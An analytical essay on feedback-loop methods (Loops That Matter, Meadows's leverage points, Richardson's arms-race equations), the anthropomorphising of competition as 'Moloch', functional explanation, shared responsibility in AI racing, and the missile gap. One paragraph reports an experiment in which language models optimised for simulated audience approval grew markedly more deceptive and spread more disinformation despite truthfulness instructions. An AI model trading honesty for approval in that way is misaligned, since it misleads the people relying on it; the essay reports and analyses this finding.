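Most models have more than three loops, and the loop that contributes most to change often differs between the beginning and the end. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) proposed a way to follow these shifts. It defines a loop, or a set of loops, as dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change across all connected stocks in a given period.

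The method starts by scoring single links. Suppose z = 2x + y, and in one time step x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, so z rises from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen by 4 instead of 5. The link from x to z therefore scores 4/5, and the link from y scores 1/5. The score is negative when the effect moves in the opposite direction to its cause. For a link from a flow to a stock, the score is the size of the flow divided by the net change in the stock.

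A loop's score is the product of the scores of all its links. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute values of all the loops' scores gives a relative score between −1 and 1. The computer repeats this calculation at every step of the simulation.

Schoenberg and colleagues apply the method to a model of how a new product spreads by word of mouth through a million people, starting with one user. In the reinforcing loop, new users tell more people about the product, which brings in more users. In the balancing loop, each new user leaves fewer people who have not yet bought it, which slows sales. In the first year the reinforcing loop accounts for practically all of the change. Between year 9.5 and year 9.625, its relative score falls from 0.535 to 0.488, while the balancing loop's goes from −0.465 to −0.512. The balancing loop therefore becomes dominant just when half the people have the product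 and sales begin to slow. By year 15 it accounts for all of the change.

Another of their examples is a simulated colony of yeast whose own alcohol eventually kills it. Reproduction dominates for roughly the first half of the simulation. Then the loop through which alcohol slows reproduction takes over, followed by the loop through which alcohol kills cells, and finally ordinary deaths. An analyst who looked only at the first half would correctly identify reproduction as the dominant loop but have little warning of the collapse.

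Different methods can give different answers about which loop dominates. In a model of a firm whose inventory and workforce rise and fall together, much like those of General Electric's factories, dominance alternates between two balancing loops according to one older technique. Loops That Matter attributes the swings throughout to the longer loop, which runs from inventory through hiring to production and back. It also shows that the swings grow larger and last longer when the firm takes more time to hire or fire. A second established technique, based on eigenvalues, also traces the swings to the longer loop by measuring how much a change in a loop's gain alters the model's basic patterns of growth or oscillation. It comes closer to identifying leverage points, but it is mathematically demanding and usually requires smooth equations. One analyst had to remove a stock and rewrite parts of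 his model to use it, which changed the results.

Loops That Matter gives every loop a score of zero when nothing is changing, which is a more awkward limitation for anyone choosing a policy. Richardson's two countries, once their arms had settled at 10 units each, would have no dominant loop, although their reactions to each other keep arms at ten times the level they would otherwise reach. The analyst has to disturb the model before the method gives a result. Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method is poorly suited to models in which outside forces cause most of the change.

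The scores also depend partly on how the modeller writes the equations. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein) reports that the original scores changed when someone combined two flows or split one in two, and gives a corrected formula. According to *Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020), some published models have too many loops for a computer to list in practice, so the software searches for the strongest ones at each moment. This search has to run during the simulation because, as *Finding the Loops that Matter* explains, a model's structure does not reveal which loops will be important. The same must be true of a causal loop diagram, which shows only structure.

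### Meadows's leverage points

Even with a reliable measure of dominance, a policymaker would not know where to intervene, because the dominant loop may be the hardest to change. As a general guide, Donella Meadows listed twelve places to intervene in a system, ranked by how much effect she expected from each, with number 12 the weakest. The sustainability researcher David Abson and colleagues later sorted the twelve into four groups, which the table uses.

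| Group | Places to intervene, weakest first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and physical layout | 12. Numbers such as taxes and standards; 11. Buffers; 10. The arrangement of stocks and flows | Hungary's roads led all cross-country traffic through Budapest |
| Feedback | 9. Delays; 8. The strength of balancing loops; 7. The gain of reinforcing loops | Inheritance tax slows the growth of large fortunes |
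| Information and rules | 6. Who has access to information; 5. Rules; 4. The power to change the system's structure | Moving an electricity meter from the basement to the front hall |
| Goals and beliefs | 3. Goals; 2. Shared assumptions, or paradigms; 1. The ability to step outside any paradigm | A new leader gives an organisation a different purpose |

Her best-known example of an information flow is the US Toxics Release Inventory. A 1986 law requires manufacturers above a certain size to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. The law set no limits on emissions, but Meadows wrote that they had fallen by 40 per cent by 1990, and that one chemical company cut its own by 90 per cent to get off a list of the ten worst polluters. In her terms, disclosure created a new balancing loop, in which higher emissions caused more embarrassment,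 which led companies to cut emissions.

The 40 per cent fall is less conclusive than it looks. Companies report their own emissions, so part of the fall could come from new ways of estimating them. A few industries also strongly influence the national total, and chemicals differ so much in toxicity that a fall in total weight may not mean an equal fall in danger. Without similar factories exempt from reporting for comparison, it is hard to tell how much emissions would have fallen anyway.

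*Leverage Points*, a later version of Meadows's list, ranks replacing people, including politicians, among the weakest interventions, alongside changing other numbers in a system. A new person who faces the same information, goals and rules will probably do much the same as the old one. The exception is people at the top, who can sometimes change the goal of a whole organisation or country. Meadows gives Ronald Reagan as an example, but argues that the growing power of corporations helped him succeed. Replacing a leader can therefore be one of the weakest interventions or one of the strongest, and people may only find out which after the new leader takes office.

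Taxes are just as hard to place. Meadows lists them among the numbers at 12, pollution taxes under balancing loops at 8, and progressive income tax under reinforcing loops at 7. She explains that a number becomes a leverage point when it affects something higher on the list, such as the gain of a loop. That is sensible, but it makes the ranking hard to refute, since one can reclassify any tax that turns out to have a large effect.

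Meadows called the list a work in progress and warned that it was dangerous to generalise about complex systems. She first proposed it in a moment of frustration at a meeting about global trade, drawing on decades of other people's analysis. She supports the order with examples, most of which involve a single change. In the Dutch houses with the meter in the hall, people used 30 per cent less electricity. This suggests that information can matter, but not that it matters more than, say, a higher price. A proper test would compare changes of similar cost at several levels of the same system.

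Such a comparison is easy to make in a model. Meadows held that reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop is usually more powerful than strengthening balancing loops. In Richardson's equations, though, either cutting both reactions from 0.9 to 0.8 or raising both fatigue terms from 1 to 1.1 brings each country down to 5 units. Reducing grievance by the same proportion as the reactions has a much smaller effect, as Meadows's ranking would suggest. One small model can't settle a claim about systems in general, but this one shows that the order may depend on the system.

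### When several models fit the same data

Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of the two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations allow, and he took this as support for them. However, it could also have grown exponentially if each country's arms industry and generals had pushed it up regardless of the other side, or if both alliances had been responding to a third power. The remedies would differ, because a treaty that made the alliances react less to each other would do little about pressure from a domestic arms industry.

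Later researchers estimated the equations statistically for many pairs of rivals. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence of stable equations. One of the more promising cases was India and Pakistan, whose spending fitted a Richardson-type model from 1962 to 1997. The relationship then seemed to break down, around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Researchers also had to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a period and the length of delays, and Smith points out that someone with enough choices can keep searching until an estimate confirms what they already believed.

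Early data give especially little information about balancing loops that have yet to take effect. For example, two versions of the word-of-mouth model might each start with one user and an initial growth rate of 150 per cent a year, but one has a million possible buyers and the other has 2 million. After five years they have about 1,805 and 1,806 users, a difference too small for a survey to detect. After 15 years, the second has about twice as many users as the first. Someone who had only the first five years of sales could fit either version equally well.

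The modeller also decides what to include in the model. Suppose each country reacts to a rival's arms with a strength of 0.6, while fatigue and grievance are both 1. Two such countries alone settle at 2.5 units of arms each. If a third country reacts in the same way, each country responds to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so all three arm without limit. An analyst who left out the third country could estimate the relations between the other two correctly and still wrongly predict stability.

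Finally, relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people may respond differently once the policy changes. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. If two countries sign a treaty with inspections, each will see more of what the other has. They might react less because they no longer have to assume the worst, or more because every small violation becomes visible. An analyst cannot tell from past spending which will happen. Richardson seems to have understood that his numbers described habits rather than laws of nature, since he wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

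### The record of the world models

The most famous large-scale attempt to apply these methods began in 1970, when Jay Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a loose network of people looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. As Hayes (2012) recounts in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home and had a working version a few weeks later. The model connected population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Forrester identified growth in population and industry as the leverage point and concluded that political leaders were pushing it in the wrong direction. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Meadows then built a larger model for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which has sold 10 million copies.

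In a 1973 review subtitled "Measurement without Data", the economist William Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not drawn the relationships in his model from data or empirical studies. The model also left out technological progress, and it linked better living standards to faster population growth, whereas populations generally grew more slowly in richer countries. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misused the evidence by comparing one relationship that holds everything else constant with figures from countries that differ in many ways at once.

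Their reply identifies a real mistake that people can make when testing a single arrow of a diagram, but it does not answer the complaint that no measurements supported the arrow. Researchers at the University of Sussex raised related concerns in a rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth* that was longer than the book, and Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that the modellers generally overstated how suitable their world model was as a policy tool. Opinion remains divided, and an essay on the website Resilience argues that it was Nordhaus who misunderstood how complex systems work, because economists tend to expect smooth and gradual change where real systems may suddenly collapse.

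In 2008 Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three scenarios from the 1972 book with data from 1970 to 2000. The closest match was the "standard run", in which the world continues as before and collapses in the mid-twenty-first century. Gaya Herrington made a similar comparison in 2021 using a revised version of the model. Two scenarios matched best, one in which growth gives way to collapse and one in which rapid technological progress leads to a milder decline.

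These comparisons are fairer tests than a fit to past data, and they count against the view that the book's projections were simply wrong. But population and industrial output were still rising over most of the period, which a model without any limits would also have matched. The collapse depends on balancing loops, such as the growing cost of extracting scarce resources, that would dominate only later. As with the two markets in the word-of-mouth model, agreement during the growth phase is weak evidence of when or how growth will end, and Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios differ on this.

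### Complexity and AI governance

Some writers on AI governance now recommend similar methods. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that laws that sort AI systems into risk categories treat risk as a fixed property of each system, even though companies will change their behaviour in response to the categories. He proposes that regulators map the actors, their incentives and the loops that amplify harm, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they observe the effects.

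Paz illustrates the problem with an invented case. A regulator requires bias audits for high-risk systems that make decisions about jobs or credit. Companies respond by splitting each system into a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, none of which counts as high-risk alone. Every component passes its checks, but discrimination continues because it arises from how the components work together. Small companies that cannot afford to comply leave the market, and the large ones gain market share.

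The story is plausible, and it may contain a reinforcing loop if companies get better at avoiding the rules as they grow. But Paz provides no signed diagram, no estimates of how strongly companies respond, and no simulation. He writes that the pattern has occurred repeatedly, without giving an example. His paper is at an earlier stage than Richardson's equations, which show what one would have to estimate. Models of races between AI developers do have equations, and researchers have begun to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

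To measure the loop in Paz's example, a regulator would need records of how companies divided up their systems before and after the rule, and rates of discrimination in the final decisions rather than in each component. It would also need to know how many small companies left the market and why. If it introduced the rule in some sectors earlier than in others, it could compare the sectors to find out whether companies respond as Paz expects.

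## What goes wrong when a process is described as if it had aims?

People who discuss AI rarely use equations like Richardson's and are more likely to say that the market wants cheaper labour or that the race demands speed. This is anthropomorphism, which means describing something that has no mind as if it had beliefs, wishes or plans. Most people who talk this way know that a market has no wishes, but such phrases can still cause mistakes, because someone who imagines an agent will expect it to look ahead and to respond to threats and offers.

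### Critch's warning

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch writes that competitive pressure doesn't "care" whether companies automate managers or engineers first, as long as they eventually automate both. The quotation marks are his, and he warns readers not to anthropomorphise such processes. He thinks calling them agents would create more confusion than it is worth.

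For readers who want to do so anyway, he offers an informal definition. A process that runs on several "host" agents is itself an agent if its boundary, the line between it and its surroundings, cuts across theirs, and if it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. A bank meets both conditions, since it includes what its cashiers do at the counter but not what they do at home, and it opens as usual when one of them is ill.

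Critch's definition of an agent covers processes that are robust and spread over several hosts, but it doesn't require beliefs, aims or foresight. A traffic jam seems to meet the definition. It includes the speed of each car but not the driver's choice of music, and it persists while cars leave at the front and others join at the back. Yet nobody expects a traffic jam to pursue a goal. Calling competition an agent in this sense therefore gives no reason to expect it to plan.

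### Moloch and the polluted lake

Scott Alexander (2014) personifies competition on purpose in *Meditations on Moloch*. He remarks that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything", but he finds the image powerful because imagining the system as an agent makes it obvious how little the system resembles one.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month, so a thousand farms without filters earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run.

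| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer gains $299 a month by switching off the filter, no matter how many others have already done so. If everyone switches it off, everyone is $700 worse off than if nobody had. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each farmer does best if all the others sign and he doesn't.

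"Moloch" is a name for this pattern of payoffs, but in popular use it is easily mistaken for a cause of the pattern. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking, for example, suggests thinking of Moloch as "acting on" a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the lake example, the price of the filter, the effect of the waste and the farmers' wish for profit are enough to produce the dilemma, without anything acting on it.

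### Where the image misleads

Suppose the authorities fine each farm $400 a month for running without a filter. On Alexander's numbers, switching off the filter now leaves a farmer $101 a month worse off, so the pollution stops, whereas a demon that wanted the lake polluted would look for another way to pollute it. Some farmers may try to bribe the inspectors, but then the farmers are doing the planning, and an investigator can find out who they are and what they stand to gain.

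A process without foresight can still overcome obstacles, provided that each step brings an advantage. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists each of two drugs, only about one in a trillion resists both. Bacteria that resist only one drug are killed by the other, so partial resistance brings no advantage and doesn't spread. When doctors give the drugs one after the other, resistance to each brings an advantage as soon as it appears, and the bacteria can acquire both. An enemy with foresight would prepare for both drugs whether they came together or in turn.

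People who think of a process as an agent also tend to assume it has a single aim. Competition rewards whatever attracts customers, investors and staff, and what attracts them differs between markets. Critch cites policy research that found historical races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom, and he expects competition to work differently in different industries.

An experiment by the AI researchers Batu El and James Zou shows how much can depend on what is rewarded. According to their abstract, reprinted in Liberman's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), they trained language models to win over audiences in three simulated settings. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation.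 This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

El and Zou optimised the models for approval from simulated audiences, and deception increased along with approval. Describing this as competition wanting lies would be misleading, because the same training might have favoured accuracy if the audiences had been able to check the claims. Because the audiences were simulated, the figures are also weak evidence of how much real customers reward deception.

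Another mistake is to look for an enemy to defeat or bargain with. Alexander describes an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who refuses. Every citizen, including the leaders, hates the rules. Killing the president would change nothing, and there is nobody to negotiate with. The rules would end if all the citizens could stop following them at once, so the practical task is to help them coordinate.

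Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who advised Critch on the concept, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles, such as producer and consumer. He would ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, where regulation applies and whether companies are likely to capture the regulators. These questions can also reveal real opponents, such as a company that lobbies against a safety rule. Calling the process Moloch may hide these opponents and affect how much people hold them responsible.

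Describing incentives as a demon may also make them seem harder to beat than they are. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that the picture would change if they were only 95 per cent selfish. If each farmer valued a dollar of another farm's profit at 5 cents, switching off a filter would still cost the other 999 farms $999 in total, but the farmer would count this as a loss of about $50. That is much less than the $299 gain, so the pollution would continue. It would stop if the filter cost $50 a month, or if farmers valued each other's dollars at 30 cents. On this reading, a little kindness is enough when the remedy is cheap. The calculation leaves out reputation and the threat of retaliation, which could also help.

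### Does a benefit explain a practice?

Describing a process as if it had aims also encourages people to explain a practice by who benefits from it. For example, if weak safety rules benefit the largest AI companies, people may conclude that this is why the rules are weak. Philosophers call an explanation of something by its useful effects a functional explanation.

Explaining something by its benefits can be sound. *Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations* gives two persuasive examples: birds have hollow bones because these make flight easier, and shoe factories are large because large-scale production is cheaper. But a true statement about something's benefits may not explain why it exists or is the way it is. Mammals could not live on Earth if it were much closer to the sun, yet this doesn't explain the Earth's distance, because no process adjusts it to suit mammals.

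The shoe factory example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). The social theorist Jon Elster replied in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that Marxists should abandon it and analyse the choices of individuals instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* places this debate in analytical Marxism, a movement prominent in the 1980s.

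Elster set strict conditions for functional explanations, which explain a practice by its benefits. The practice must benefit some group, the people who produce the benefit must not intend it, and the group must not recognise where it comes from. Most importantly, the benefit must sustain the practice through a feedback loop that passes through the group. If factory owners expand because they have calculated the savings, their intentions explain the size of the factories and no functional explanation is needed. If they expand for various reasons and only those with large factories stay in business, the savings explain the size through selection. Elster accepted that arguments about markets eliminating unprofitable firms had the right form, though he doubted that they were correct.

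Cohen agreed that some mechanism must link the benefit to the practice, but he thought one could accept the explanation without knowing the mechanism. Long before Darwin, naturalists had good reason to think that animals had certain organs because the organs were useful. Cohen thought that a reliable pattern could justify the same kind of conclusion about society. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* gives the pattern as "If (if A, then B), then A". In the shoe industry, for example, if large factories would bring savings, then large factories appear. A researcher could test this by comparing industries, without knowing whether owners plan their expansion or competition removes the small firms.

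AcaWiki reports the objection that a third factor may be responsible. Suppose a new railway lets a factory sell to a whole region, which makes large factories cheaper to run. The railway also brings in rich investors, who buy up workshops for prestige. Factories would then grow wherever size brought savings, but not because of the savings. A tax that cancelled the savings would not shrink the factories, although Cohen's pattern suggests it would.

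Cohen seems right that people can have evidence for a loop before they understand it. But Elster's demand is more useful to anyone who wants to change the loop. If safety rules are weak because companies lobby against them, limits on lobbying may help, but they would achieve little if the reason is that regulators cannot afford to hire engineers. The companies would benefit from the weak rules in either case, so we can't tell from the benefit alone which remedy would work.

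### When agent language is justified

Attributing aims to companies and states lets people successfully predict that a company will sue a rival or that a state will defend its border, so a general ban on such language would go too far. Three tests help to separate these cases from talk about what competition wants.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged agent language by whether it helps with prediction. In what he called the intentional stance, one assumes that something has sensible beliefs and desires, and works out what it should do given them. This is the best way to play against a chess computer, because nobody can follow the electronics and most people know nothing about the program. Dennett's contrasting example was a lectern. Assuming that it wants to stay where it is leads to the correct prediction that it won't move, but people can predict that without the assumption.

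Saying that competition wants automation often adds no new prediction. Anyone who knows that automation reduces costs and that customers prefer low prices already expects more automation. When the claim does add a prediction, such as that competition will prepare for a law before it passes, the prediction is wrong unless some company or trade association does the preparing.

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, proposed a stricter test in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists may treat an organism as an agent if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons all help it catch prey and ultimately reproduce. Unity weakens when parts of an organism evolve at the expense of the whole. Some genes, for example, are passed to more than half of an animal's offspring even though they make the animal less healthy.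 Okasha is more sceptical of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best variants.

A company whose departments work towards the same targets has some unity of purpose, and loses it when the sales team promises products that the engineers refuse to build. Competition between companies is more like natural selection. The companies that survive may be very good at pursuing profit, but that doesn't give the competition an aim of its own. Critics of Critch have asked how companies could come to maximise production if no participant has that goal.

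In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to form beliefs and goals and to act on them, which a group can do only if its judgements are reasonably consistent. Majority voting can make a group's judgements inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three directors of an AI company agree to release a model if the safety tests were reliable and the results were good, and not otherwise. One director thinks both are true, another trusts the tests but thinks the results were bad, and the third thinks the results were good but distrusts the tests. A majority then accepts each condition for release, but a majority also votes against release, which contradicts the rule they agreed on.

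To act as an agent, the company needs a procedure for such cases. It could vote only on the two reasons and let the decision follow, but it would then release the model even though two of its three directors oppose this. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgements are not always those of most of its members, so treating the group as an agent can explain things that a survey of its members would miss. Many companies and states have such procedures, but a market does not. One company may buy chips because it expects demand to soar while another sells them because it expects a crash. Prices combine some of this information, but nobody makes a decision for the market as a whole.

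### What the experiments found

*Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) tested whether agent language affects people's forecasts. Students at Cornell University were shown how a stock index had moved on six days, three with rises and three with falls, and were asked where it would close the next day. They also read a short comment. Some students read an agent metaphor, such as an index that "climbed higher", while others read an object metaphor, such as an index that fell off a cliff, or a plain description.

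On a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), students who saw charts and agent metaphors gave an average forecast of 4.73 after rises and 3.22 after falls. The 1.51-point difference measures how strongly they expected the trend to continue. The difference was 0.55 with object metaphors and 0.42 with plain descriptions. Daily stock market movements are close to random, so there was little reason to expect any trend to continue.

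When students saw the same prices as a table of numbers, the differences were 1.05, 0.75 and 0.93, and the metaphor had no statistically significant effect. Morris and colleagues argue that charts help people picture the index as a moving creature. If readers had only taken agent metaphors as a sign that the commentator was confident, they say, the effect should have been just as strong with tables. But for the students' own forecasts, the gap between charts and tables could have been due to chance. The metaphors also affected what students thought the commentator expected more than what they expected themselves, and once the analysis allowed for this, there was no significant effect on their own forecasts. The students may have been deferring to a commentator who sounded sure. The article reports 64 participants, but its statistical tests imply 108.

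Morris and colleagues then collected 1,454 descriptions of stock indices from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 used agent metaphors and 433 used object metaphors. Commentators used a higher proportion of agent metaphors on days when prices rose, and more object metaphors when they fell. If people talk about AI in the same way, rising benchmark scores would encourage agent language, which might make further rises seem more certain. But expecting a trend to continue is less clearly an error for AI, because capabilities have been rising for years.

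Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) asked participants to read a report about rising crime in an invented city and suggest what to do about it. In one version of the study, the reports differed by a single word. Of the participants who read that crime was a beast, 71 per cent suggested stronger law enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. The virus group was more likely to suggest social reforms such as better schools. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime statistics.

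Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphors. They added a version without a metaphor, and in two experiments they also asked people for their opinions before they read the text. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, so the answer choices no longer separated the two approaches well. With updated materials, they again found an effect.

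These results suggest that a single metaphor can influence people, but that the effect is fragile and depends on how researchers measure it. Most people also already have opinions about crime. The experiments used brief texts and hypothetical choices, so they can't show whether years of hearing about an AI race would affect a minister's decisions.

### Translating "competition wants firms to automate"

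A safer habit is to translate agent language into statements that someone could check. The claim that competition wants firms to automate contains at least four:

- **Variation:** some firms automate more of their work than others.
- **Selection:** firms that automate more grow faster, while the rest shrink or close.
- **Copying:** managers imitate firms that have automated.
- **Time:** selection and copying happen quickly enough to matter over the period in question.

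Let p be the share of a market that automated firms hold, and s the amount by which their yearly growth exceeds that of other firms. Suppose also that managers copy what they see around them, so that the fraction of the other firms that automate each year is c times p. Then the share changes at the rate

dp/dt = (s + c) · p · (1 − p)

and the time it takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent is about 4.4/(s + c) years. The table uses invented numbers.

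| Growth advantage of automated firms (s) | Strength of copying (c) | Years from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 15 |

In the last row, automated firms grow more slowly than the others, but automation still takes over the market because managers copy one another, so it would be a mistake to explain its spread by its benefit. The effect of a remedy also depends on why automation spreads. A tax that lowered s from 0.1 to −0.1 would delay automation by about six years if copying is strong, but would reverse it if there is no copying. If managers copy out of fashion, publishing reliable figures on the results of automation might achieve more than the tax.

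The translation also changes what one expects to happen to a firm that refuses to automate, because the firm's prospects now depend on how much faster an automated rival grows. If the rival's growth rate is higher by 0.1 per year, the firm's size relative to the rival halves in about seven years, which might be long enough to find loyal customers or persuade a government to act. If the difference is 1 per year, the halving takes about eight months, which would leave time for very little. Saying that competition "wants" automation makes the firm seem doomed in either case.

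Where customers can't leave, as with a local water monopoly, selection is weak and automation depends mainly on what managers and owners choose. And if all firms buy the same AI system from one supplier, competition between them can't remove a fault in that system, however much damage it does, because every firm has the same fault.

Markets also differ from bacteria because the people in them look ahead. Investors who expect profits later can fund companies through years of unprofitable automation that selection alone would have stopped. Because investors' plans depend on what they expect, a credible announcement of a future rule could slow automation before the rule changed any firm's costs.

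## Does blaming a process excuse the people in it, or strengthen it?

A structural claim can do harm even if it is accurate and doesn't describe markets as wanting things. Saying that anyone in charge of an AI company would have acted as its present leaders do may make those leaders seem blameless. And governments and companies that believe they are in a race may act in ways that start one.

### Young on liability and shared responsibility

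In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible when people follow the rules and the result is still unjust. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Flats near her job cost too much, so she buys a car so that she can live further out, and then can't afford the deposit a landlord there demands. Nobody she deals with breaks the law, and some of them try to help, but she may end up homeless.

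Young contrasts two ways of assigning responsibility. Under the liability model, we blame or punish a person whose voluntary action caused the harm and who had no good excuse. This works if Sandy's landlord evicts her illegally. For harm that comes from many people acting within accepted rules, Young proposes a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it. They can meet that responsibility only by acting together. Because it concerns future action, having it doesn't make them guilty for having taken part. People who have more power over the process or benefit more from it have to do more.

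Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that people get off too easily if responsibility only looks forward. Someone who had a duty this year to help change an unjust structure, and did nothing, would start next year with a clean record, though we should be able to blame them for that failure. Maeve McKeown, in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), adds that powerful actors could end some structural injustices and deliberately maintain others, and that they deserve blame as well as a share of the work. Young thought we may criticise people who neglect their share, but should not treat them as guilty of the injustice. That seems right for someone who buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop, but much less so for the head of a company that sets the terms for the factory.

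### "Our rivals would build it anyway"

The head of an AI company might defend a dangerous system by saying that rivals would have built it anyway. The strength of this defence depends partly on how soon they would have done so. Suppose criminals use a new model to steal €10 million a month until banks install better checks a year after its release. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model four months later, the thefts would have come to €80 million instead of €120 million. The defence therefore applies to at most €80 million of the losses, and to less if the rival would have added safeguards that this company left out.

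Even when the outcome would have been the same, the excuse is doubtful. If two people each put a fatal dose of poison in someone's drink, neither can escape blame by pointing to the other. Competition is different because a company that holds back may lose its business, and we sometimes excuse people who act under pressure. But losing market share is a weaker excuse than a threat to one's life, and it becomes weaker as the danger to others grows.

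A better version of the defence is that the company's presence improves the outcome. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. People who care only about outcomes would tell him to accept. Williams thought that George's own part in the work also mattered morally, so the better outcome alone could not settle what he should do. An AI executive who argues from outcomes has to show that the company is more careful than whoever would replace it. The executive also has to show that adding a competitor doesn't make the other companies go faster, a problem George doesn't face because he would only fill a post that someone else would otherwise take.

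If five companies could each build the system, each leader can truthfully say that it would exist without them, but the five together can't. Young's model fits this situation well, since none of them can stop the process alone, but each can work for a rule that binds the others. Five executives can also organise much more easily than millions of shoppers, though competition law may prevent them from agreeing to delay a product.

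An executive who sincerely blames competitors therefore has a reason to support rules that restrain them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes many companies and investors opposing such rules instead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz financed a website against a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The website carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and the group's head argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation.

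An executive can oppose a particular bill in good faith. California can't regulate a laboratory in Beijing, and the bill may have had other faults. But an executive who campaigns against every rule that would also bind competitors helps maintain the pressure that supposedly leaves no choice. Young's liability model applies to the decision to campaign, because we can identify who made it and what they wanted from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) observes that an official policy of racing either puts real pressure on AI companies or gives those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". Only internal records or later conduct are likely to show which it did in a given case.

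### How a false belief can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money.

Richardson's equations show when this can happen in an arms race. In the earlier example, each country reacts to the other's arms with a strength of 0.9, and both settle at 10 units. If A always thinks B has one unit more than it does, A arms against the imaginary unit, B responds to A's real purchases, and A responds in turn. A ends up with 14.7 units and B with 14.3. B now has more than the 11 units that A wrongly believed it had at the start.

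If e is the size of the overestimate and G is the gain of the rivalry loop, B's arms rise by

e · G / (1 − G)

If the gain is at least one half, B therefore ends up with at least as many arms as A first mistakenly thought it had. If the countries react to each other with a strength of only 0.1, the gain is 0.01 and B's arms barely change, so A's belief remains false. A still wastes some money on arms it doesn't need.

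### The missile gap

The best-known example of a race based on a mistake began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By early 1960 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140–200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign that year.

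*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird published by the CIA, lists several causes of the mistake. The Soviet government kept its programme secret, American agencies had few sources inside the country, some analysts were biased, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. The gap also compared the missiles the United States planned to build with those the Soviet Union only might build.

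Spy planes and the first reconnaissance satellites gradually corrected the picture. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10–25 launchers that could fire ICBMs at the United States, according to the Office of the Historian's declassified *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, who later recalled the estimate as exactly four missiles, against about forty American ones. On either figure, the United States was ahead. But the threat to Western Europe was real, since the Soviet Union also had some 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets.

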